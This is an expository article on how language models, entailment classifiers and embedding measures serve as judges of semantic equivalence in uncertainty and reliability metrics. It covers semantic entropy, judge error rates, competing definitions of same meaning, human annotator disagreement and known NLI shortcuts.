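# Language models as judges of semantic equivalence in safety and reliability metrics

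## Why reliability metrics ask a model whether two answers mean the same

An equivalence judge is an auxiliary model that decides whether two texts, usually two outputs of a language model, mean the same thing. Many measurements of language models depend on such decisions, because researchers want to know whether a model gives the same answer when they repeat or reword a question, and whether that answer agrees with the known one. A person could make most of these decisions quickly, but an evaluation can need many thousands of them, so researchers use a second model. The published score therefore depends on both the model under test and the judge.

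### Ten answers with one meaning

Suppose a researcher asks a model "What is the capital of France?" ten times and gets ten differently worded sentences, all of which name Paris. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also used ten samples. A standard measure of how much the answers vary is their entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the distinct answers, where p is the share of samples that gave each one. Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and grows as the answers spread out. Comparing the answers as strings gives ten distinct answers with a share of 0.1 each and an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30, the highest value that ten samples can produce, while comparing their meanings gives one answer and an entropy of zero.

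*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 when the two Paris answers are counted as one. If "Rome" replaced "It's Paris", the model would be spreading its probability over three cities, yet the entropy over strings would still be 0.94, so a measure based only on strings can't distinguish the two cases.

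Grading has the same problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe a response as right if it belongs to the set of correct answers. When that set has one member, comparing strings is enough. In mathematics the set may be infinite, but symbolic rules can often recognise its members. Ordinary language allows too many paraphrases to list, and no comparable rules exist for recognising them.

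Exact matching often marks correct answers wrong over trivial differences in form. *PoTRE* (2026), a paper on reasoning methods, lists 7/5 marked wrong against a key of 1.4, and "Option I" marked wrong against "I". In *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, "the entire limb" failed to match "entire_limb", and a range typed with an en dash failed to match the same range typed with a hyphen. The benchmark's developers initially counted 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs as reasoning failures. When they inspected the questions behind most of those cases, they found that models had often given the right answer in other words.

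Their remedy was to give eleven questions a fixed set of options and keep matching strings, without using a judge. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, also kept exact matching, after normalising word forms and accents. The organisers reasoned that a measure of similar meaning would accept "having cake/bread" for breakfast where the right answer is a croissant. This reasoning has some merit, because exact matching rejects many right answers but seldom accepts a wrong one, so nearly all its errors are wrongful rejections. A judge of meaning removes many of these but adds some wrongful acceptances, and nobody knows the balance between them without measuring it.

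### Three kinds of judge

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), identifies three kinds of model used to judge whether two answers mean the same. One is a classifier for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. These classifiers are small by current standards, and for each pair of texts they output a probability for each of the three labels. Kuhn and colleagues used one called DeBERTa-large. They attached the question to each answer, since "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, and treated two answers as equivalent only if the classifier judged that each entailed the other. This test, called bidirectional entailment, remains common. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, uses it to group answers.

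An embedding model instead turns each text into a vector, and two texts count as equivalent when the similarity of their vectors exceeds a chosen threshold. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) sets the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.75. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, tunes it to best separate hallucinated answers from sound ones. This tuning is sensible for a detector, but the threshold that predicts errors best may not be the one at which meanings begin to differ.

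The remaining option is to prompt a general language model with the question. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question with two possible answers and asked whether one entails the other. Developers often run a simple string comparison first. *C³PO* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several media, sends only answers that fail an exact match to a language model, which replies yes or no. With any kind of judge, a measurement at the level of meaning is, as Liang and colleagues put it, "only as faithful as the implementation" of the equivalence relation it uses.

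### The jobs a judge does

The best-known use is semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's sampled answers after a judge has grouped those with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary in that a different random seed would have produced something else. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the protein variant KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and G12D on the next. The safety question is whether a system should answer or should abstain and warn its user. The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time.

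Answer matching means asking a model whether a free-form answer is equivalent to a given reference answer. Chandak and colleagues distinguish it from the harder task of judging an answer without a reference. Answer matching is used to measure how often a model is right. Testing an uncertainty score also requires knowing which answers were wrong, and a judge model commonly provides those labels too. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on sentence-length answers, GPT-3.5 grouped the samples and GPT-4 graded the answers.

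Other metrics score the agreement between pairs of outputs to test whether a model behaves the same way in the same situation. Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used a graded similarity score based on embeddings to compare models' free-form decisions in a wargame. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could produce more inconsistency than random sampling did. A judge can also check the inputs to such a study. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions and found conflicting answers in up to 47% of the paraphrase sets. Before the test, a language model and an NLI classifier both had to accept each paraphrase as equivalent to the original. This check matters because a paraphrase that changed the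 meaning would have made a consistent model look inconsistent.

Sometimes another system uses the judge's verdicts directly. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a text-only model question a vision model about an image that only the vision model could see. A language model acting as judge counted how many repeated samples agreed with each reply, and the text-only model received this count with the reply. An error in the count misleads the text-only model while it is still deciding what to ask next.

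Researchers also count distinct outputs to address the opposite concern, that models vary too little. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each of many open-ended requests, grouped them with a fine-tuned classifier, and counted the groups. Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.04 distinct responses and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. The classifier applies a looser standard of equivalence than bidirectional entailment, treating two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other.

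Finally, a judge's verdict can serve as a reward in training. The model produces an answer, the judge compares it with a reference, and a match earns a point. A false verdict here changes the model itself, whereas in the judge's other uses it distorts a number or a decision. For safety, it matters whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

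A judge that answers yes or no can go wrong in two ways. A *false merge* occurs when it calls two outputs with different meanings equivalent, a *false split* when it calls two outputs with the same meaning different. To count them, researchers need people to label the same pairs. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, contains such a count for a language model that graded GPT-4o's answers. If "correct" stands for "equivalent to the official answer", the results per 1,000 answers are these:

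| | People: equivalent | People: different |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: equivalent | 612 | 9 (false merges) |
| Judge: different | 108 (false splits) | 271 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly equivalent pairs that the judge calls equivalent, here 612 of 720, or 0.85. *Specificity* is the share of truly different pairs that it calls different, here 271 of 280, or 0.97. Youden's index, *J*, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.82 for this judge. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that ignores its input has a J of 0.

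Most papers report a simpler measure, raw agreement, which is the share of cases on which the judge and people agree. Here it is 88.3%. Raw agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. If 95% of the pairs in a test differ in meaning, a judge that always replies "different" reaches 95% agreement with a J of 0. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. In the table, p_e is 0.55 and kappa is 0.74. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, found that raw agreement overstates their power to discriminate by tens of percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same effect in safety judges, whose verdicts on translated versions of a response sometimes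 matched mainly because one label was so common.

Sensitivity and specificity do not change merely because the mix of pairs changes, but agreement can. Suppose the judge in the table kept both rates on a new set of 1,000 pairs, of which only 50 were equivalent. Its agreement with people would rise to 96%, yet it would call about 73 pairs equivalent and be wrong about roughly 30 of them. The judge would therefore be much worse for a metric that relies on those merges, despite its higher agreement.

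*AUROC* evaluates the final uncertainty score rather than the judge. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, across 30 combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that grouping helps. But a judge also decided which answers counted as wrong, so its errors affect the AUROC, as do those of the model that grouped the answers.

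### From agreement to a valid score

Authors who use a judge usually check it against people on a sample and then trust the score. The step from the check to the trust is an inference, which can be written out:

1. The judge agrees with people on most pairs.
2. Its remaining errors are unrelated to what the metric measures.
3. Such errors average out in the score.

Therefore the score tracks meaning.

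Papers usually give evidence only for the first premise. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that their NLI classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Faghih and colleagues report 92–98% agreement on about 1,250 pairs of questions. The classifier in *NoveltyBench* reached 79% on 100 pairs. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes, concludes directly from this premise that judge quality is "not a significant source of error", because its judge agreed with two human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's outputs as the truth or apply rough corrections.

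How well a judge agrees with humans depends on which humans do the labelling. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two panels. The correlation was 0.43–0.61 with three experts and 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers, although the crowdworkers' ratings were not just noise. Scoring a summary's quality depends more on taste than deciding whether two short answers match, so the gap is probably smaller for equivalence, but it will remain wherever people apply different standards of sameness.

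The claim that a judge's errors are unrelated to what is being measured is much stronger than the claim that they are few. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified, while human raters accepted them. If two models know the law equally well but one writes more briefly, such a judge may rank the brief one lower. Repeating the judgment does not fix this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes random instability, where the same judge changes its verdict between runs, from systematic bias, which remains however many runs are averaged. Adding judges also helps little if they err on the same items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations within single-model juries of 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Mixing model families did not by itself make the errors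 independent. Those juries chose the better of two responses, so the figures may not apply to judgments of equivalence.

The premise about averaging fails because errors cancel in an accuracy figure only when false merges and false splits are equally numerous. The table above shows 9 false merges and 108 false splits, so the judge's labels give GPT-4o an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from human labels. Better agreement between the judge and people narrows this gap but may not close it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of rare knowledge, reports 90–93% agreement between people and its judge, GPT-5.6-Sol. The judge ranked four models in the same order as people did, but scored all four too high, by an average of 1.44 percentage points. The largest excess, 2.01 points, was for GPT-5.6-Sol itself, though with only four models that may be chance.

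Even purely random errors by the judge can bias a score in one direction. When a model gives ten sentences that all name Paris, the judge can only err by treating sentences with the same meaning as different. These errors make the score overstate, on average, the uncertainty in the model's answers.

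## What counts as the same meaning

Sensitivity and specificity compare a judge's verdicts with the truth about which pairs are equivalent, so computing either requires a definition of equivalence. Researchers use at least five, and a verdict that is correct under one can be wrong under another.

### Five notions of sameness

The strictest standard for sameness of meaning is bidirectional entailment. In formal logic, A entails B if B is true in every situation where A is true, so two statements that entail each other are true in exactly the same situations. Natural language inference (NLI) research has rarely held to this definition. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) explain in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that the field settled on an informal one, in which a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely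 true. The large datasets used to train NLI classifiers record everyday inferences of this kind.

Paraphrase is a looser standard. Bhagat and Hovy (2013) note in *What Is a Paraphrase?* that a strict paraphrase must have exactly the same meaning, but linguists usually accept approximate sameness. They call texts that convey approximately the same meaning in different words *quasi-paraphrases*, and list 25 kinds of change that produce them. Some are harmless, such as replacing "bought" with "acquired". Others alter the meaning more, such as replacing "this weekend" with "this Saturday", or "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube". Two annotators judged ten sentence pairs for each kind of change. On average, they accepted 80% of the pairs that swapped a general term for a specific one, and 70% of those that swapped an action for its possible future effect.

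Two texts can also be equivalent as answers to a particular question. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) says a candidate answer can replace a reference answer if it contains at least as much relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only because the question asks which types of teachers are retiring. The relation is deliberately one-way, since a candidate may improve on the reference. For a question about which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, the reference was "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted a candidate that added "or the use of immunosuppressive medication". If the longer answer had been the reference, the shorter one would have lacked relevant information.

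In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) propose a symmetric version, in which two outputs are equivalent if they give the same factual answer to the question. To train a judge without labelling pairs by hand, they assume that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. This is true when a question has only one correct answer, such as the capital of France, but not for "List a capital city in Africa", a prompt in *NoveltyBench*, because Cairo and Nairobi are both correct but are different answers.

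*NoveltyBench* counts two outputs as functionally equivalent if the second would not benefit a user who has already seen the first. This test concerns usefulness more than truth. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two stories with the same plot but different character names. Neither story entails the other, but they count as equivalent because the second offers the reader nothing new.

Graded similarity replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper on modelling disagreement between annotators, describes a dataset in which four experts rated how closely 500 pairs of questions paraphrased each other, on a scale from −5 to +5. Embedding models produce such numbers automatically, but no threshold can group answers correctly if pairs with different meanings score higher than pairs with the same meaning. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and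 changed only the key fact in each, so that every new version contradicted the original. The mean cosine similarity between the two versions, measured with a general-purpose sentence encoder, was 0.91.

### Pairs on which the notions disagree

The table applies the four yes-or-no notions to pairs like those that reliability tests often produce. The verdicts follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

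| Pair of outputs | Bidirectional entailment | Quasi-paraphrase | Same answer to the question | Functional equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1998" and "1 October 1998" | different | same | depends on the precision needed | depends on the order |
| "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" | different | different | different | different |
| "It's Paris" and "It might be Paris" | different | same | same, if hedges don't matter | same, if hedges don't matter |
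| "I can't help with that" and "That information is not available" | different | doubtful | same, since neither answers | depends on the user |
| "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", with the question | same | same | same | same |
| The same pair without the question | different | different | undefined | undefined |

The dates come from an example in which Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the date, so the judge put them in separate groups and semantic entropy flagged a confabulation. This grouping is correct under bidirectional entailment, but Farquhar and colleagues present the case as a failure because the difference between day and year was probably irrelevant to this question. It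 would matter to a lawyer working out whether a deadline had passed. Functional equivalence is also difficult to apply here because its definition doesn't specify which output the user sees first. A user who has seen the year may benefit from the date, but a user who has seen the date learns nothing from the year.

The answers about the cancer drug sotorasib, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", differ by one letter. They have different meanings under all four notions, yet their similarity score may well be higher than that of "Paris" and a full sentence about Paris. If a user asked only which gene the drug's target comes from, however, both answers would name the right gene. They would then count as equivalent under Hoche and colleagues' notion, but probably not under Bulian and colleagues', because "G12D" adds something misleading.

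Definitions of same meaning also differ on hedging. Bhagat and Hovy accept "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses might accommodate 40 students" as quasi-paraphrases, although the hedged sentence does not entail the unhedged one. *Propaganda AI* (2025) likewise ignores differences in hedging when it groups answers from several models to find those that diverge from the majority. This suits a search for models that take different positions, but it is less suitable for measuring uncertainty. A model that answers "It might be Paris" on half of its runs has expressed some doubt, and a judge that ignores hedges leaves that doubt out of the score.

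Of the two refusals in the table, one expresses unwillingness and the other a lack of information. A researcher who counts refusals of harmful requests needs to keep them apart. In a test of factual knowledge, neither answers the question, which is a reason to merge them. But if a model refuses on every run and the judge groups all the refusals together, semantic entropy is zero, the value that indicates complete certainty about an answer. To avoid this when testing GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unclear".

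Identical strings can differ in meaning if they answer different questions. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?" but not when it answers "Where did Chopin die?" This matters for any study that compares outputs across prompts.

### What grouping requires

To sort outputs into groups, a judge's verdicts must form what mathematicians call an equivalence relation. Such a relation has three properties:

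- *Reflexivity*: every output is equivalent to itself.
- *Symmetry*: if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A.
- *Transitivity*: if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C.

A relation with these properties divides any set of outputs into non-overlapping groups. Semantic entropy needs such groups because the groups' shares of the samples must add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues also use transitivity to reduce the number of comparisons. Their algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, assuming the other members would give the same result. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but if they all mean the same, the algorithm needs only nine comparisons.

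Strict logical entailment in both directions satisfies all three requirements because it groups statements by the exact situations in which they are true, so each statement belongs to only one group. The everyday standard of "most likely true" does not satisfy all three. Suppose statements A, B and C are each true in ten equally likely situations. If A and B share nine of those situations, each makes the other 90% likely. The same can hold for B and C while A and C share only eight. A judge that requires 90% in both directions will then accept A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but reject A and C.

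Under any standard of "close enough", the entropy can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. Suppose a model, asked how far away a town is, answers "30 miles", "32 miles" and "34 miles", and a judge treats distances as equivalent if they differ by no more than two miles. The judge then matches 32 with both 30 and 34, but does not match 30 with 34. If the answers arrive in the order 30, 32, 34, the algorithm starts a group with 30, adds 32, then compares 34 with 30 and starts a second group. If 32 comes first, the other two join its group. The entropy is 0.64 in the first case and zero in the second, although the answers are the same and the judge has applied its rule correctly every time.

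The problem also arises in rules that researchers use. For short factual claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues replaced bidirectional entailment with a looser test, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This test would fix the BSkyB case by merging "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it would also merge "1998" with "3 March 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998".

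*Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026), a medical study, instructed GPT-5-mini to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and to separate those that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Ceftriaxone and cefotaxime are different drugs in the same class, so both instructions apply and the model has to choose between them.

People's similarity judgments can violate symmetry, because the order of two items can change how similar people find them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati had two groups of participants rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first. For example, people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. One explanation is that people start from the features of the country they read first,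 and China brings to mind its size and economy, which North Korea does not share.

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They used four sampling temperatures and three wordings, for a total of 96 settings. All the models gave some asymmetric scores, but fewer than ten settings showed a significant effect in the human direction that went away when both orders appeared in one prompt. At the 5% significance level, chance alone could produce about five significant results in 96 tests, so this is weak evidence of a human-like bias. The asymmetric scores are still a reason to run a judge in both orders, since even unsystematic asymmetry can make a grouping depend on which answer comes first.

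Bulian and colleagues' one-way relation works well for grading against a reference answer, because each comparison has a fixed direction and the answers do not need to be grouped. Grouping sampled answers with this relation requires a further rule.

### People disagree about entailment

People may apply even a single definition differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 raters, who moved a slider to mark how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around one value. To test this, the researchers fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of curves to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held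 back. Where the two differed, the mixture usually predicted better. In 20% of the pairs, a second cluster of opinion had more than a fifth of the weight. The judgment for one such pair depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, since longer texts are more tiring and tired raters give noisier ratings. However, noise alone would not split raters into camps, and the evidence for separate camps also grew between words and sentences, though not between sentences and paragraphs.

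In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from two standard NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They screened annotators with a test and kept checking them on items with clear answers. The new majority label differed from the official one in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These figures overstate the problem for NLI as a whole, because the researchers chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and about 5% of the full MNLI development set.

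Some of the changed labels look like corrections. Three of the five original annotators said that a woman on a bench wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that this doesn't follow. Other pairs have no majority label. The new annotators split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), which examines 3,113 pairs with 100 labels each, excludes 28 pairs from its majority-based analyses because their leading labels were tied.

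Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate labelling mistakes from legitimate differences. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and gave 1,933 explanations for their labels, then judged whether each combination of label and explanation was valid. This second round took place two months later under blinded conditions, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study that reuses the data. A label that its own annotator later rejects is probably an error, while conflicting labels that are all judged valid are better evidence of real variation. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at telling errors from real variation, but it did worse than people.

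Some researchers no longer treat disagreement as a defect. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that variation is inherent in understanding language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that scores models on how well they recognise variation in people's judgments. Its four tasks include paraphrase and NLI.

Most of this evidence concerns one-way inferences between sentences of general prose. Bidirectional entailment needs two such inferences, and disagreement can arise over either one. But short factual answers to a known question leave less room for interpretation than image captions or fiction do.

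### Whether a judge can have an error rate

If people disagree about the right verdict, it is not obvious that a judge can be wrong. One view is that most disagreement comes from an incomplete question, and that the truth is fixed once someone states the purpose and the context. Bulian and colleagues showed raters a question, a passage containing the answer, and the two answers to compare. In early rounds they asked whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, which often confused raters. A longer question that spelled out what counted as a loss or an unwanted addition worked better. They left out the word "equivalence" because raters might interpret it differently. With these instructions, two random ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement comparable to kappa, was 0.84. Bhagat and Hovy's annotators,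 who decided only whether two sentences were paraphrases, reached a kappa of 0.66. Because the materials and the statistics differ, this comparison gives only tentative support to the view that disagreement comes from incomplete questions.

This view explains the BSkyB case well, since a statement that the year is enough would settle it, but it explains other cases less well. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) traces disagreement to incomplete guidelines, annotator behaviour, and uncertainty in the meaning of the sentences. Better instructions can remove the first and careful screening can reduce the second, but uncertainty about whether "technological advances" include advances in electronics may remain after both.

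The opposing view is that several groupings can be valid even when the purpose is clear. Testoni and Calixto call the clustering of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined", because the result depends on phrasing and on the level of abstraction. They conclude that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, and they checked 50 randomly chosen clusters by hand. Yet two reasonable groupings can produce different scores. If a model answers "ceftriaxone" five times and "third-generation cephalosporin" five times, the entropy is zero when the drug and its class count as the same, and ln 2 (about 0.69) when they don't. Using one rule for every model makes the scores more comparable, but a model that switches between naming drugs and naming classes will still look less certain under a rule that separates the two. Farquhar and colleagues advise care when comparing very different models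 and contexts.

More than one grouping can be valid, but some are wrong. It is hard to think of a medical purpose for which "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" would be the same drug target, so a judge that merges them is wrong under any sensible standard. An error rate therefore makes sense for pairs that a stated standard settles. For contested pairs, if a share *q* of people call a pair equivalent, a judge that gives one fixed verdict agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability at most *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger. This ceiling is 93% for the woman with headphones and 50% for the parachute, and a judge that reaches it has made no identifiable mistake.

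The practical course is to state the standard, collect several human labels for each pair, and report sensitivity and specificity on the pairs where labelers agree, along with the share that remained contested. Omitting that share would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Nie and colleagues found that 2020 NLI models were almost perfect on pairs with high human agreement but barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement, so a judge's published error rate can depend heavily on how many contested pairs were in its test.

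## Entailment and paraphrase models as judges, and their known errors

Judges make errors on easy pairs as well as contested ones. The errors on easy pairs follow patterns that depend on how a judge compares texts and what its training data contained. NLI classifiers and embedding measures compare texts differently, so they tend to fail on different pairs.

### How an NLI classifier reaches a verdict

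DeBERTa, the model behind Kuhn and colleagues' judge, learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then trained it further on the MNLI dataset. To create MNLI, crowd workers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely not true (contradiction).

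Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" on one run and "It's Paris" on another. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two answers as follows:

1. Attach the question to each answer, which gives "What is the capital of France? Paris" and "What is the capital of France? It's Paris".
2. Join the two texts into one sequence, with a special token to mark the boundary.
3. Run the classifier on the whole sequence to get three raw scores, z₁, z₂ and z₃, for entailment, neutral and contradiction.
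4. Convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)). Scores of 3, 1 and −1, for example, become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.
5. Take the most probable label as the verdict for this direction.
6. Swap the two texts and repeat. The answers are equivalent only if both verdicts are entailment.

In Step 5, entailment can win with a probability below one half if neutral and contradiction split the rest. This seems to matter little in practice. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) also tried adding the neutral and contradiction scores together before comparing them with entailment. The results barely changed because the models almost always gave a single label more than half the probability.

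Requiring entailment in both directions can lower sensitivity. If the classifier recognises a true entailment 95% of the time and its errors in the two directions are independent, it accepts 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of truly equivalent pairs. The errors are probably not independent. Sensitivity can range from exactly 90%, if the classifier never fails in both directions on the same pair, to 95%, if it fails on the same pairs in both directions.

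In return, the judge makes fewer false merges. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports entailment 10% of the time. To merge two unrelated answers, it must make this mistake in both directions, which happens 1% of the time if the errors are independent. The reduction is much smaller when one answer does entail the other. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", so a single mistake in the other direction is enough to merge them, and the false merge rate is 0.95 × 0.10, or nearly 10%.

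The accuracy of over 92% that Kuhn and colleagues measured also depends on well-formed answers. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes a model's output much more random, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the source passage. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's classifications at this temperature by hand, only 61 were correct. The size of the classifier and the subject matter may also affect accuracy. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (2025) reports accuracies of 79%, 85% and 89% for three sizes of DeBERTa on 100 hand-labelled pairs of medical answers and model responses. With so few pairs, the gap between the two larger models could be due to chance.

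A grader with a reference answer can test entailment in only one direction. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) tests whether the generated answer entails the reference, so a wordy answer can pass if it contains the right one. Omitting the reverse test avoids the loss of sensitivity it causes, but also removes its protection against false merges.

### How embedding measures decide

Sentence embedding models represent each text as a vector, typically of about a thousand numbers. Training moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Swapping the texts does not change the result. Comparing ten answers takes ten runs of the model, while an NLI classifier may need 90 to test all 45 pairs in both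 directions. However, because the embedding model compresses each text separately, a detail that matters for the comparison may have little influence on the vector.

A similarity threshold that suits one embedding model may not suit another. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, examined sentence pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar. Most of the embedding models gave these pairs similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave them between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.75 would separate most of the pairs under some models and could merge many of them under E5. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found fixed cosine similarity thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95 in the code of nine software components.

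BERTScore, the measure that Lamparth used in the military crisis study, compares texts token by token. A language model first gives each token a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore then matches each token in the first text with the most similar token in the second, and the average of these similarities is the precision, P. Matching in the other direction gives recall, R. The usual final score is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

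Because BERTScore averages over tokens, it can give a high score to two answers that differ in one crucial word. Suppose two ten-token answers differ in one token, whose best match has a similarity of 0.5, while the other nine match perfectly. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95, even if the token that differs is a drug's name. In a longer answer, the same difference would lower the score even less. BERTScore also needs a threshold to judge equivalence. A study can avoid choosing one by using the raw score, but that score still understates such differences.

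### Shortcuts that older tests exposed

A classifier can score well on a test by learning cues that happen to correlate with the right label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict NLI labels from the hypothesis alone. The correct label depends on the premise, which the classifier never saw, but it still labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, and 53.9% of the MNLI test set drawn from the same genres as the training data. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35% on each.

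The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They often used words such as "nobody", "never" or "nothing" to write a contradiction. They added a reason or purpose to write a neutral sentence, and replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", to write an entailed one. Length was also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues retested three full NLI models. The best scored 87.6% on the MNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, but 64.1% on the rest.

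Later models do much better on the full test. RoBERTa-large, for example, scores 90.6% on MNLI. But a total score does not show how much a model relies on such cues, and new datasets can still contain them. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on word overlap reached an F1 score of 57% before the developers filtered the data and 40% on the hard set afterwards.

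Word overlap is the subject of HANS, the test that McCoy and colleagues built. They suspected that NLI models used three shortcuts:

- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any sentence made from its words. This wrongly gives "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly gives "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced".
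- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This wrongly gives "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept".

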